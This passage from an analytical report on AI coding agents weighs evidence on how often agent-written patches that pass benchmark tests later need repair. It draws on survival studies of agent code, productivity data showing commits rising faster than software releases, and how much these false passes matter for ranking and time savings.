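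These rates are well below 11%, but they measure something different, because maintainers had already rejected some bad patches and many pull requests are less risky than a bug fix. The study also misses faults that were fixed after more than 30 days or in a different file. Consistent with the evidence on disorderly runs, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same project had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

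Studies of how long code survives look more favourable to agents. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that, with each pull request counted equally, people changed agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate for human lines in the same projects. Xia and Miller found no significant difference. The follow-up study *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* ran 88 versions of the analysis on one dataset to see why such results disagree. For Devin, 15 of 22 versions showed that people changed its code sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

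Survival is a weak sign of correctness. People rewrite good code to add features, and a wrong line can last for years if nobody runs it with the input that exposes it. The reason for a change is more informative but harder to establish. When the follow-up study applied Xia and Miller's method to its own data, the finding about repairs depended on how it sorted changes into bug fixes and other work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed fixes in a different way and also found more of them for agents, so a modestly higher repair rate for agents seems likely.

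### From commits to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines, by 140% once interactive agents were added, and by 180% with autonomous agents. Releases, the finished versions that users install, rose much less, by 30% according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the research. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but total usage didn't.

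False passes could explain part of this gap, since a patch that needs repair produces two commits but only one working feature. But Demirer and colleagues didn't measure defects, and they offer a broader explanation. They argue that releasing software also takes human work that AI hasn't sped up, so writing code faster shifts the delay to that work. It includes checking patches, deciding what to build, and finding people who want it.

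### Whether the concern is overstated

Someone who only wants to compare models may not need to correct the scores for false passes. Yu and colleagues ranked 30 leading agents before and after applying their stricter tests, and found a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation would probably be higher if the comparison included weak agents too. Near the top, small score differences are a bigger obstacle to ranking than false passes. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that none of 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified could be ordered reliably with only 500 tasks. So a buyer can use uncorrected scores to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but not to estimate how much checking the strong model's patches need.

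Fixes may also be quick. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the same agent made 69.6% of the repairs to its own pull requests, and half of the first fixes within 30 days came in the first week. Suppose each patch saves a developer two hours. At an error rate of 11%, the agent still saves time overall if a wrong patch takes less than 2 / 0.11, or about 18 hours, to find and fix. Most bugs in ordinary web pages probably take less than that. A fault that silently corrupts customers' records for six months takes far longer, and such faults are also the least likely to appear in a count of repairs made within 30 days.

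The best objection is that human patches fail too. Wang and colleagues used the human fix as the standard, so there is no human rate to compare with their 11%, and some programmers working from the same issue would surely have made the same mistakes. In the field data, agents' pull requests were about 1.6 times as likely as human ones to need a fix, a real but not dramatic difference. But the total number of repairs matters as well as the rate. If a team doubles its output and each change is 1.6 times as likely to need repair, it has 3.2 times as many repairs to make.
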